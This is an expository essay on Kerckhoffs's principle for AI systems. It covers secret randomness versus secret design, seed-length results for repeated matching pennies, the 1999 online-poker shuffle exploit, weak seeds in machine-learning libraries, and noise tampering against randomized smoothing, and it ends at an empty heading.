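# Kerckhoffs's Principle for AI Systems: Public Design, Secret Randomness

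## The principle, and what it would mean for an AI system

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small secret key. It goes back to an 1883 article by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, and cryptographers still follow it. Computer security researchers adopted it in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers have since done the same. For an AI system that faces opponents, the principle would mean that the algorithm, the trained weights and the probabilities of its actions could all be public. Only the random numbers used to make its individual choices would stay secret.

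### From army ciphers to computer security

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher system. Two people who exchange a few letters can use almost any ingenious trick, but an army needs one method that serves many commanders for an unlimited time, and those commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they please. Nobody disputed that the system should work by telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. The other three requirements were contested. The system had to be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It could not depend on being secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. And the correspondents had to be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

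Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of a system, its tables, dictionaries and devices, and not to the key. The French army then used a code dictionary, and he objected that a book held by so many people could be compromised in any battle, even if every clerk was honest. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

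The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the idea exact in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each of which turns messages into cryptograms, together with the probability pᵢ that the sender picks Tᵢ. Choosing a key means choosing i. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities. In general, the intended reader differs from the enemy only in knowing i. All the secrecy therefore comes from the range of keys the sender might have picked, and a system with a single key has none because anyone can apply the one inverse.

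Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that assuming they do is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to eventually discover the system. He added that game theory likewise assumes that the opponent "finds out" the strategy in play. This comparison matters for AI systems because they mostly choose actions rather than encipher messages.

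*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "open design" among its security principles, meaning that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) goes through those principles one by one for trained models and keeps open design.

### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

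The simplest reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret design is that a key is easier to replace. If the enemy captures a key, the correspondents can pick another, but replacing a captured design means inventing a new one, testing it and getting it to everyone who used the old one. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that every secret is a point where a system could break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite the rule about secrecy often forget the one about changing the key. Both rules are needed because a key that nobody can change is hardly better than a secret design.

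A second reason comes from Shannon's definition. When a codebreaker does not know whether a message uses a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches between several alphabets), Shannon advises treating the type of cipher as part of the key. Hiding the design then amounts to making the key slightly longer. With three equally likely types, it multiplies the enemy's possibilities by three. By contrast, the key of a simple substitution cipher is one of the 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, roughly 4 × 10²⁶. Experts can also guess at a design because there are few sensible ones, while a random key has no pattern to guess at.

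However, a large number of keys is not enough to make a cipher secure. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of enciphered English normally leave only one possible key for a simple substitution, so the messages themselves can reveal the key. Kerckhoffs also did not think that changing keys would rescue a weak cipher. He considered the ability to change them essential but warned against relying on it in the middle of a long campaign, because the enemy can read every new message immediately until the keys change.

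### What a published AI system gives away

The AI systems discussed here are bounded, meaning that each is built for a defined task with limited scope. The usual setting is Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, in which advanced AI takes the form of many separate services rather than one agent with open-ended goals. Much of the appeal of these services is that people can document and test them, and so know in advance what they will do.

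An opponent can know this too. If a program that sorts files into malicious and harmless always gives the same answer to the same file, a criminal with a copy can keep editing a malicious file and testing it on the copy until it passes as harmless. The criminal can then send it to the real target, where it works the first time. The same is true of a game-playing program that always makes the same move in the same position. Papernot notes that an attacker generally has much less work to do when the defender commits to an approach first, and publishing a deterministic system is about as complete a commitment as a defender can make.

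An adaptive attacker knows the design of a defence and tailors the attack to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs altered to fool a trained model, treats this as the only opponent worth testing against. It argues that trying standard attacks on a new defence shows little because people tuned those attacks to older defences.

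The proposed solution is to publish the probabilities and keep only the result of each random draw secret. The documentation would state that in a given situation the system does A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Testers could examine both actions and their probabilities. An opponent could read the same document and still not know which action comes next. In Shannon's terms, the enemy knows the family of transformations and the probabilities pᵢ, but not which i was chosen.

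### One round of rock-paper-scissors

Game theorists call this kind of rule a mixed strategy. It assigns probabilities to actions and picks one at random. Suppose a program plays rock, paper and scissors with published probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so their expected score is r − s per round. Playing rock gives s − p, and playing scissors gives p − r. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can gain by playing that move. They are all zero only when r = p = s = 1/3. The opponent's expected score is then 0 whatever they play, so reading the documentation doesn't help them.

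An opponent can exploit any other mixture. If the program plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, the opponent's best response, the strategy that does best against that mixture, is to play paper every time. This wins 0.1 per round on average. A program's exploitability is how far its average earnings against a best response fall short of the value of the game, which is the average a player can guarantee by playing as well as possible. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so the exploitability here is 0.1. A program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and so does one that picks its moves by an elaborate fixed formula if the opponent knows the formula and its inputs.

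The equal mixture averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, whereas a program that detected the habit could win every round. The guarantee covers only the average, so the mixture can still lose any single round. The guarantee also requires each draw to stay hidden until the opponent has moved. An opponent who learns the draws in advance can win every round, just as they could against a program that always plays rock.

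### Where the random numbers come from

The most direct way for the system to make random choices is to draw fresh randomness for each action, for instance from a physical source, and never reuse it. Computers more often start from a seed, which is a short random string, and use an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a long sequence that determines all their random choices. The generator is part of the public design, so anyone who learns the seed can compute every choice in advance.

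Someone who sees only the choices may also be able to work backwards to the seed. This is feasible with many ordinary generators, even though their output looks irregular. A cryptographic generator is one whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness, so past draws are of no practical help in predicting the next. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because it is quick and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the safety of a short seed rests on a conjecture, though cryptographers have tested it for decades.

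Kerckhoffs accepted a similar limit. He thought that a system without secrecy could be undecipherable in practice but not mathematically. Shannon later showed that a public system can achieve perfect secrecy, but it needs as many possible keys as possible messages. For a system that acts, the counterpart is fresh randomness at every step. A seed requires less randomness but relies on limits to the opponent's computing power. Theorists have proved that, given those limits, a short seed can suffice in a simple repeated game.

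### Two tests for a secret

A designer could call almost anything a key, so Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to justify whatever they keep secret. They say a legitimate secret generally has two properties. It must be easy to replace, meaning an efficient algorithm can produce a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be nonextractable, meaning an attacker who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers.

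Carlini and colleagues contrast two ways of adding randomness to a classifier. In the first, the system draws new noise at inference, each time the trained model processes an input. An attacker who knows the distribution of the noise still doesn't know the next draw, and Carlini and colleagues count this as following Kerckhoffs's principle. In the second, the designer picks one random vector v and adds it to every output. Because the model f is public, an attacker can send an input x, receive f(x) + v, compute f(x) on a private copy and subtract it to recover v with a single query. The vector passes the test of replacement, since picking another is easy, but the attacker could recover each new vector with one more query.

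This still allows a fixed key, meaning a secret chosen once and used for many actions or queries. Ciphers routinely use fixed keys, and they can do so because cryptographers have worked hard to make the output hide the key. A designer who puts a fixed key into an AI system has to do the same for that system's output.

Trained weights do badly on both counts, so they belong with the public design. Papernot describes how an attacker can send selected inputs to a hidden model, record its predictions and use them to build a substitute model. Different models tend to err on many of the same inputs, so an input that fools the substitute will often also fool the original. An insider may also leak the weights, or someone may recover them from a device that runs the model. Replacing them means training again, which is expensive, and if the new model shares most of the old one's errors, most of what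 the attacker learned will still apply.

### The case for hiding the design anyway

Hiding a design can still be useful. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue for openness in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they concede that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct. If a builder takes every known protective measure and also declines to explain the system, attackers may have a harder time because they first have to work out what they are attacking. This delay has some value because nobody knows how to build a perfect system.

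They object to relying on secrecy. An owner who counts on it may feel secure without being so, because a flaw is in the system whether or not anyone has published an attack. They add that secrecy tends to make systems worse over time, because it also keeps out people who would have found and reported the flaws. Carlini and colleagues give an idea of how much work it adds for reviewers. When Athalye and others examined a set of defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. A volunteer reviewer may well not put in those hours, though an attacker with enough at stake will.

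Kerckhoffs answered a version of the argument from delay. Some authorities held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages must stay secret for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. The second point applies fairly strongly to AI systems. An attacker has to work out a hidden design only once and can then use that knowledge against every copy, and the owner may never learn that the attacker has worked it out.

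Publishing a design improves it only if competent people study it and somebody fixes the flaws they find. Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system remain secure if its design becomes known, but it does not require publication, and Hall and colleagues do not ask for every detail to be disclosed. An operator can meet the principle's standard and still keep details secret as an extra precaution. However, evidence that the system is secure has to come from tests in which the attackers had the design, not from the secrecy.

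### Three questions to put to every case

Secret randomness protects a system only if the published distribution is safe when known. In rock-paper-scissors it is, because the right mixture leaves the opponent with no reply that wins more often than it loses. Many tasks lack this protection. Suppose the malware filter draws fresh randomness for each file and has a 1% chance of passing one particular malicious file. An attacker who knows this can submit the file 300 times and will get it through at least once with a probability of about 95%. Keeping the draws secret and properly random does not prevent this, because the distribution itself contains an error and the attacker can resubmit the file until that error occurs.

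A system that acts in public reveals a little of its randomness to its opponents each time. Whether that matters depends on how the system produced the random numbers. If it draws them fresh each time, observers can't learn anything about later numbers from earlier ones. If it uses a good pseudorandom generator, observers can't feasibly predict later numbers from the ones they have seen. But the fixed vector of Carlini and colleagues is no longer secret after one query.

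Ordinary testing of the design is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million of them has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An opponent who deliberately looks for the failure may find it much sooner, so checkers need the same access to code and weights that an adaptive attacker would have. The random draw is also hard to check, because the people who run the system can see or choose the seed, and an outsider who sees only the outcome cannot easily tell whether it came from the published probabilities or from somebody's preference.

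## Repeated matching pennies played from a short secret seed

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. A predictable player loses. Theorists have worked out exactly how much secret randomness a player needs over many rounds, and the amount depends heavily on the opponent's computing power.

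### The game and its equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Any reply to a fair coin has an average payoff of 0, so neither player can gain by switching. When the game lasts n rounds, the only equilibrium is a fresh fair toss in every round, so each player uses n random bits.

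*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies the game when the players have fewer than n random bits. A player's payoff is the average per round, which lies between −1 and 1. The paper also covers approximate equilibria. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε per round by switching to another strategy.

Suppose a program takes the second role, in which it wins when the coins differ, and computes all its moves from a seed of fewer than n bits. The opponent has the program's code but not the seed, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Budinich and Fortnow proved that if the seed has at most n(1 − γ) bits, for some γ between 0 and 1, the opponent has a deterministic strategy that wins at least γ per round on average.

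### How the opponent eliminates seeds

Before the first round, the opponent lists all 2^(n(1 − γ)) possible seeds of n(1 − γ) bits and runs the program's code on each one. In each round, the opponent checks which move each remaining seed would produce next, then plays heads if most would produce heads and tails otherwise. After the program moves, the opponent crosses out every seed that would have produced a different move. This also works if the program reacts to the opponent's earlier moves, because the opponent can feed those moves into the code.

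A game of four rounds with a two-bit seed is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the code turns the four seeds into these moves:

| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | heads | heads | tails | heads | 4 |
| 01 | heads | heads | heads | tails | 2 |
| 10 | heads | tails | tails | tails | 2 |
| 11 | tails | heads | tails | heads | 2 |

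Three of the four seeds begin with heads, so the opponent plays heads. If the program plays tails, the opponent loses the round but now knows that the seed is 11 and wins the other three rounds. If the program plays heads, three seeds remain, two of which play heads next, so the opponent plays heads again. The opponent's total over the four rounds averages 2.5 across the four seeds, or 0.625 per round. The theorem guarantees only 0.5 per round here, because the seed has two bits and the game has four rounds.

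In the general proof, Budinich and Fortnow track the opponent's winnings and knowledge in a single quantity, the potential. It equals the opponent's net winnings so far minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of seeds still possible. Winning a round raises the potential by 1, and so does halving the number of possible seeds.

Let p be the share of the remaining seeds that agree with the majority, so p is at least 1/2. The opponent wins the round with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1. The program's move also shortens the list of seeds to a fraction p of its length if the opponent wins, or 1 − p if the opponent loses. On average, the base-2 logarithm of the list's length falls by −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is the entropy of the move, the usual measure of its uncertainty in bits.

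The two amounts always add up to at least 1. When p = 1/2, the opponent gains nothing on average but learns one bit. When p = 1, the opponent learns nothing but is certain to win. The sum is larger between these values. At p = 3/4, for example, the opponent gains 0.5 on average and learns about 0.81 bits. The program can therefore protect its seed only by making its moves more predictable.

With 1,000 rounds and a 600-bit seed, the potential starts at −600 because there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible seeds and the opponent has won nothing. It rises by at least 1 per round on average, so it ends at 400 or more. At least one seed always remains, so the logarithm is never negative and the opponent's net winnings are at least as large as the potential. The opponent's net winnings are therefore at least 400, or 0.4 per round, which amounts to winning about 700 of the 1,000 rounds.

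No use of the 600 bits would reduce this loss, but a program can avoid losing more by tossing fair coins for the first 600 rounds and following a fixed pattern for the other 400. An opponent who knows the pattern breaks even on average over the first 600 rounds and wins all of the last 400, for an average gain of exactly 0.4 per round. Budinich and Fortnow conclude that a γ-Nash equilibrium exists if and only if both players have n(1 − γ) random bits.

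### An opponent with limited computing time

Seed elimination works against cryptographic generators too. If a program plays a million rounds from a 128-bit seed, γ is 0.999872, so an opponent with unlimited computing power would win almost every round. Shannon used the same kind of counting to calculate how many letters of ciphertext are enough to determine a substitution key.

But 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, far too many to list. Budinich and Fortnow note that finding the majority move requires solving counting problems that have no known fast method. They therefore limited both players to polynomial time, so their computation can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

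With this limit, the players can manage with n^δ random bits, where δ is any positive number. If δ is 1/2, for example, a million rounds take 1,000 bits. Budinich and Fortnow proved that approximate equilibria with so few bits exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The approximation is close because a player's possible gain from switching strategies shrinks faster than 1/n^k for any k.

One-way functions are enough because they can be used to build a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Suppose the program plays the generator's output and some efficient opponent still wins a noticeable amount per round on average. Then the opponent must win at least one round, say round i, noticeably more than half the time. Anyone could use this opponent to test whether a string of n bits came from the generator, by using the string as the program's moves in a simulated game and checking whether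 the opponent wins round i. The opponent would win that round exactly half the time if the bits were truly random, and noticeably more often if they came from the generator. The test would therefore efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible by the definition of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. So no efficient opponent can win a noticeable amount, and if both players use generators, neither has much to gain by changing strategy.

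The proof of the converse assumes that one-way functions do not exist. Then there are no cryptographic generators either, so an efficient algorithm can distinguish the moves computed from any short seed from random moves. A theorem that Andrew Yao proved in 1982 turns such an algorithm into a predictor, which uses the moves so far to guess the next one correctly more than half the time. Each player could use a predictor against the other. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so at least one player averages 0 or less. That player would do better by switching to a predictor, so the strategies are not in equilibrium.

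Budinich and Fortnow's proof assumes the predictor has an advantage in every round. Yao's theorem guarantees an advantage only somewhere in the sequence, and that advantage may shrink as n grows. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves the matching-pennies result again without assuming an advantage in every round. In its proof, the opponent tosses fair coins until the predictor makes a guess, plays that guess once, and then goes back to fair coins. The opponent gains little, but more than the very close approximate equilibria in the theorem allow. The argument applies even to a program with n − 1 random bits, one fewer than the game requires.

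These results describe what happens as n grows, so they don't settle how long a seed should be in a particular game. With δ = 0.1, a million rounds would require only a 4-bit seed, and an opponent could try all 16 possibilities in an instant. The theorem allows δ = 0.1 only when n is large enough, and doesn't specify how large. Designers have to base the seed length on what cryptographers know about attacks on the particular generator.

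Budinich and Fortnow also show that a player can make up for a very short seed with more computing time. Suppose the opponent is limited to n^k steps for some fixed k, while the player may use a larger power of n. Then a seed whose length is proportional to log n can be enough, given a further assumption about how hard certain problems are. An opponent with more time could try every possible seed of that length, so the method suits only a player who can reliably use more computing time than the opponent. An ordinary cryptographic generator, by contrast, is designed to run quickly for its owner and still resist attackers with far more computing power.

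If the game never ends but later rounds count for less, a finite number of random bits is enough even against an unlimited opponent. Suppose each round counts for 1% less than the one before, and the players ignore gains below 0.01 in total. Each player then needs 917 fair coin tosses, by Budinich and Fortnow's formula, and can play a fixed pattern after that.

### Other games

Hubáček and colleagues extended the lower bound for players with unlimited computing power to every two-player zero-sum game. They measured randomness by entropy, so their results also cover biased draws. If playing a single round in equilibrium requires at least β bits of entropy, n rounds require at least nβ. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so an exact equilibrium over 1,000 rounds takes about 1,585 bits.

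Their proof relies on the fact that in a zero-sum game, nobody can punish a player for exploiting a mistake. Suppose one player's mixture in some round is not part of any equilibrium of the one-round game. The other player can profit in that round and then play the safe mixture, which guarantees the value of the game whatever the opponent does. So a player can't save randomness in any round without giving the other this opportunity. Hubáček and colleagues also showed that a player whose entropy falls short of nβ by a fixed fraction loses at least a fixed amount per round. They note that this follows from Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada's 2000 work on repeated games.

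When the players share some interests, much less randomness can be enough. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and a player whose opponent punishes gets −3 at best. In the equilibrium they describe, both players cooperate in every round except the last, when each tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails. If either player stops cooperating early, the other punishes for the rest of the game. Stopping early gains a player an extra 3 once but loses at least 3 afterwards, so the player never gains overall. Each player needs one random bit, however long the game is.

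The same approach works in any game where every player has something to lose, meaning that for each player, some equilibrium of the single round gives a higher payoff than the lowest the others can force on them. It therefore depends on a credible threat. A defender who can't make attackers worse off than if they hadn't attacked can't use it and has to remain unpredictable.

Outside zero-sum games, a predictable player isn't always exploitable. Hubáček and colleagues construct a game with partly shared interests in which every equilibrium takes at least n random bits. Yet a player can use none and choose the same move every round, and the opponent will get 0 whatever they do, which is no more than they could have guaranteed anyway.

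### How much an efficient opponent could win

For players with limited computing time, Hubáček and colleagues relied on Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). In that paper, Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Alice recognize Bob. An eavesdropper, Eve, knows their algorithms but not the secret. She watches their exchanges and tries to learn what Bob would send next, well enough to fool Alice.

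Naor and Rothblum's method resembles seed elimination. Eve keeps track of how likely each possible secret is, given what she has seen. If nearly all the likely secrets lead to almost the same prediction, she can stop and use it. If their predictions differ, she will on average learn something about the secret from Bob's next message. The secret contains a limited number of bits, so this process must end, and the number of messages Eve needs grows in proportion to the secret's length. The calculation may take exponential time. Naor and Rothblum proved that Eve can always learn to predict Bob efficiently, for any efficient Bob, if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

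Hubáček and colleagues treat a player's seed as the secret and the moves played so far as the messages. Their opponent plays the safe mixture until the learning algorithm produces a prediction, plays the best response to that prediction for one round, and then returns to the safe mixture. If one-way functions don't exist, this opponent beats any strategy whose seed grows more slowly than n, in any two-player zero-sum game where no single move is always at least as good as the others.

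However, the opponent gains from the prediction only once. The total gain is roughly a constant, so the average gain per round is that constant divided by n, which approaches 0 in a long game. An opponent with unlimited time would gain a fixed amount in every round. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether an efficient opponent could do this too, even in matching pennies.

*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) improves on Naor and Rothblum's algorithm and seems to answer much of this question. It studies a hypothetical world in which many problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. It shows that an efficient algorithm in that world can make good predictions at most points in a sequence, not just at one well-chosen point. The algorithm also needs fewer observations than Naor and Rothblum's.

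The theorem is about learning, so applying it to matching pennies takes a further step. Suppose a program's seed fixes all n of its moves in advance and is much shorter than n. The algorithm's average error per round is at most roughly proportional to the seed's length divided by n, which is close to 0. An opponent who played the algorithm's prediction every time would win nearly every round. So without one-way functions, an efficient opponent could apparently do almost as well as an unlimited one against such a program. The argument is less straightforward if the program reacts to the opponent's moves, because the opponent's guesses then influence the sequence the algorithm has to learn.

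Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm also does not need to know the design of the system it predicts, so if one-way functions do not exist, keeping the design secret would be a poor substitute for keeping the seed secret. They discuss this for Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set but occasionally give false positives. Earlier work had shown that without one-way functions, an attacker who knows the code of any useful Bloom filter can find its false positives, but it left open whether hiding the code would help. Hirahara and Nanashima show that it would not, unless the filter's owner used vastly more computing time than the attacker.

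### What the theorem assumes

In matching pennies, the designer knows the optimal probabilities for the program to use. A good generator lets a program play from a short seed almost as well as it would with true randomness, but no better. A program that plays heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round to an opponent who always plays heads, even if its random numbers are perfect.

A trained system gets its probabilities from training, and usually nobody can compute the correct ones for comparison. Even in poker, where the rules define the optimal strategy, programs for the larger versions of the game only approximate it. In other tasks, such as filtering malware, there may be no safe mixture.

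The theorem also assumes that the seed is truly random and that the opponent learns about it only from the moves. It offers no protection if the seed comes from something guessable, as happened in some card-shuffling software, or if the opponent can read the seed from the computer's memory.

The theorem covers only a single game of n rounds. If the program restarts from the same seed and doesn't react to its opponent, it will make the same moves in the next game, and anyone who recorded the first game can win every round of the second. Two copies that share a seed have the same weakness. Each copy needs its own seed, and each new game needs either a new seed or a generator that continues from where it stopped.

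## Card shuffles and smoothed classifiers with a weak random number generator

The theorem on short seeds assumes that the seed is random and that the generator works as published. In real software, either assumption can fail. The seed may come from a set so small that an opponent can try every one, or from something predictable like the time of day. Someone may also have tampered with the generator so that it no longer works as documented.

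### A poker site that published its shuffle

PlanetPoker, a website where people played Texas Hold'em for real money, published its card-shuffling code to convince players that the game was fair. The code came from a company called ASF Software. Arkin, Hill and colleagues in a software security group at Reliable Software Technologies used it to work out every card at the table, and explained how in *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker* in September 1999.

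Before each hand, the program put the 52 cards in a standard order and seeded a pseudorandom generator from the server's clock. It then went through the deck and swapped each card with one in a randomly chosen position. A real deck can be in any of 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶. But this generator took a 32-bit seed, and because the program started from the same order every time, each seed produced only one deck. So at most 2³² decks could occur.

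The seed was also the number of milliseconds since midnight, and a day has only 86.4 million of them. By roughly matching their own clock to the server's, Arkin and colleagues reduced the possibilities to about 200,000, which corresponds to a window of 200 seconds. Their ordinary desktop computer could check about two million seeds a minute:

| What the cheat knows | Possible decks | Time to check them all |
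|---|---|---|
| The generator takes a 32-bit seed | about 4.3 billion | about 36 hours |
| The seed is the time in milliseconds | 86.4 million | about 43 minutes |
| The server's clock to within 200 seconds | about 200,000 | about 6 seconds |

The small number of seeds and their predictability are separate flaws. Even if the 32-bit seed had been random, a network of computers could have searched all 4.3 billion possibilities during a game. A longer seed would not have helped if it still came from the clock.

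### How five cards reveal the deck

In Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards and bets. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, and later two more, one at a time, with a round of betting after each deal. A cheating player therefore knows five cards with three of the four betting rounds still to come. Arkin and colleagues' program generated the deck for each candidate seed until it found one with those five cards in the right places. It then displayed everyone's hand and the remaining shared cards.

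Five cards are enough because there are 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48, or about 312 million, ways to fill five given positions in the deck. If the 200,000 candidate decks are spread fairly evenly over these, the chance that any wrong deck also matches is about 1 in 1,600. The player's own two cards would not be enough, since about 75 wrong decks would also match them. Finding one correct seed also gave the program the server's clock time to within a few seconds, and it could then identify the deck in later hands in under a second.

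### Repairing the shuffle

The published code had two other flaws that even perfect random numbers would not have fixed. A programming error meant that the last card in the starting order could never end up last. The swapping method was also biased. With three cards, swapping each card in turn with one chosen at random from all three gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps. There are six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so some orders come up more often than others. The correct method swaps each card only with itself or a later one, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sequences, one for each order.

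Arkin and colleagues recommended this method along with a 64-bit seed from a hardware device that measures something physically unpredictable. They argued that the program doesn't need to be able to produce all 52! decks, because players see only a tiny fraction of them. A simple calculation supports this. By the last round of betting, a player can see seven cards, and there are about 674 billion ways to deal seven cards in order. With 2⁶⁴ equally likely seeds, about 27 million decks would still match all seven. Even a player with unlimited computing power could not tell which was the real one, as long as every hand had a new seed. Several players pooling their cards could narrow it down much further, so a longer seed would be safer.

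How ASF repaired its shuffle is less clear. In *Internet Gambling Exploit*, McGraw (1999) reported that the company had taken corrective action, that the cheating program no longer worked, and that the page with the code was gone. Arkin and colleagues confirmed that ASF had changed its algorithm, but they had not examined the new one. Players therefore knew that one attack had stopped working, but not whether the new shuffle was sound. Arkin and colleagues thought it was a bad idea either to publish a bad algorithm or to keep it unpublished.

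### Small and predictable seeds in machine-learning software

Image generators often have the same problem. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise determined by a seed and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a written prompt. Some people sell their prompts, and an attacker who knows the seed can search more effectively for the prompt behind a published picture.

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps only the last 32 bits of any seed when it generates noise on a CPU. The reference code for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 picked from only 100,000 seeds. The starting noise leaves a trace in the finished picture, so Mächtle and colleagues generated the noise for every possible seed and chose the closest match. They recovered the seeds of all 50 pictures they took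 from a public website, in about 140 minutes each, so the seeds were extractable in Carlini and colleagues' sense.

Mächtle and colleagues propose to fix this with a cryptographic generator that has a 256-bit seed. It would make the noise step about eight times slower, but that step takes less than 0.04% of the time needed to generate a picture. Hugging Face, which maintains one of the affected libraries, acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change. The practical harm may be fairly small, since using a wrong seed made the recovered prompts only about 5% worse on average.

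*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the random number generators in machine-learning software and finds some that are seeded from the clock. One example is in TensorFlow Federated, which lets many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. The server can add noise to their combined updates so that the result reveals little about any one person's data, a method called differential privacy. The seed for this noise comes from the server's time and increases predictably each round. A participant who can guess the starting time to within ten seconds has 10 million possible seeds to try at microsecond precision, or about 23 bits. By trying them all, the participant could identify the noise and subtract it.

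Current checks may not reveal this weakness. Prabhu and colleagues used a tool designed to detect violations of differential privacy to test a library with and without a cryptographic generator. The tool reported about the same number of violations either way.

### Randomized smoothing

Privacy noise has to be secret, but in other uses the noise only needs the right distribution. One example is randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image has a limited effect on the vote because the noisy copies of the changed image are much like those of the original.

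Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out in 2019 exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than half, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius R is 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree and 0.58 if 99% do. This is a slightly cautious version of the formula, which assumes that all the other copies get the same rival label.

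The guarantee depends on p, which is a property of the model, the image and the noise distribution. An attacker who knows all three still can't find an adversarial example inside the true radius. But the system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an image for which it gives a misleading estimate, so the system should draw the noise after it receives the image. It can safely publish the noise afterwards.

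### Tampering with the noise

If the noise has the wrong distribution, the system estimates the wrong p and certifies the wrong radius. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested how far an attacker who controlled the random numbers could exploit this. They used 500 small photographs from a standard collection and estimated the radius for each from 10,000 noisy copies. They compared the false radius with the true one for the images that got the same label with and without the attack.

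The first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with another kind. Uniform noise more than doubled the radius for 28% of the images. But the classifier then correctly labelled only 128 of the 374 images it had got right with proper noise, so its owner would probably notice. Gaussian noise with all the minus signs removed more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images and left 287 of the 374 labels correct. Such noise never makes a pixel darker, so it tests the model on only some of the possible changes.

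If the radius is inflated, the owner may trust a prediction that an attacker can change. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on another set of images, the chance of finding an adversarial example was 17% at 1.5 times the true radius and 53% at twice the radius.

The second attack altered the generator in NumPy, a standard numerical library. NumPy normally makes each Gaussian number from 64 random bits. Eight bits select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign and the other 55 set the position within the slice. Dahiya and colleagues changed the code so that it sometimes flipped the sign bit from minus to plus, which alters at most one of the 64 bits.

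In the crudest version of the attack, the code flipped every minus sign, and the certified radius for one image grew to 81 times its true size, the figure given in the paper's abstract. In the subtlest version, the code flipped only every fifth minus sign, so 40% of the numbers were negative instead of 50%. The classifier still got 363 of the 374 images right. The radius more than doubled for 5% of the images, and the largest increase was 18-fold. A similar attack on the bits that select the slice more than doubled the radius for 4% of the images, and the largest increase was sixfold.

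### Why the standard tests missed it

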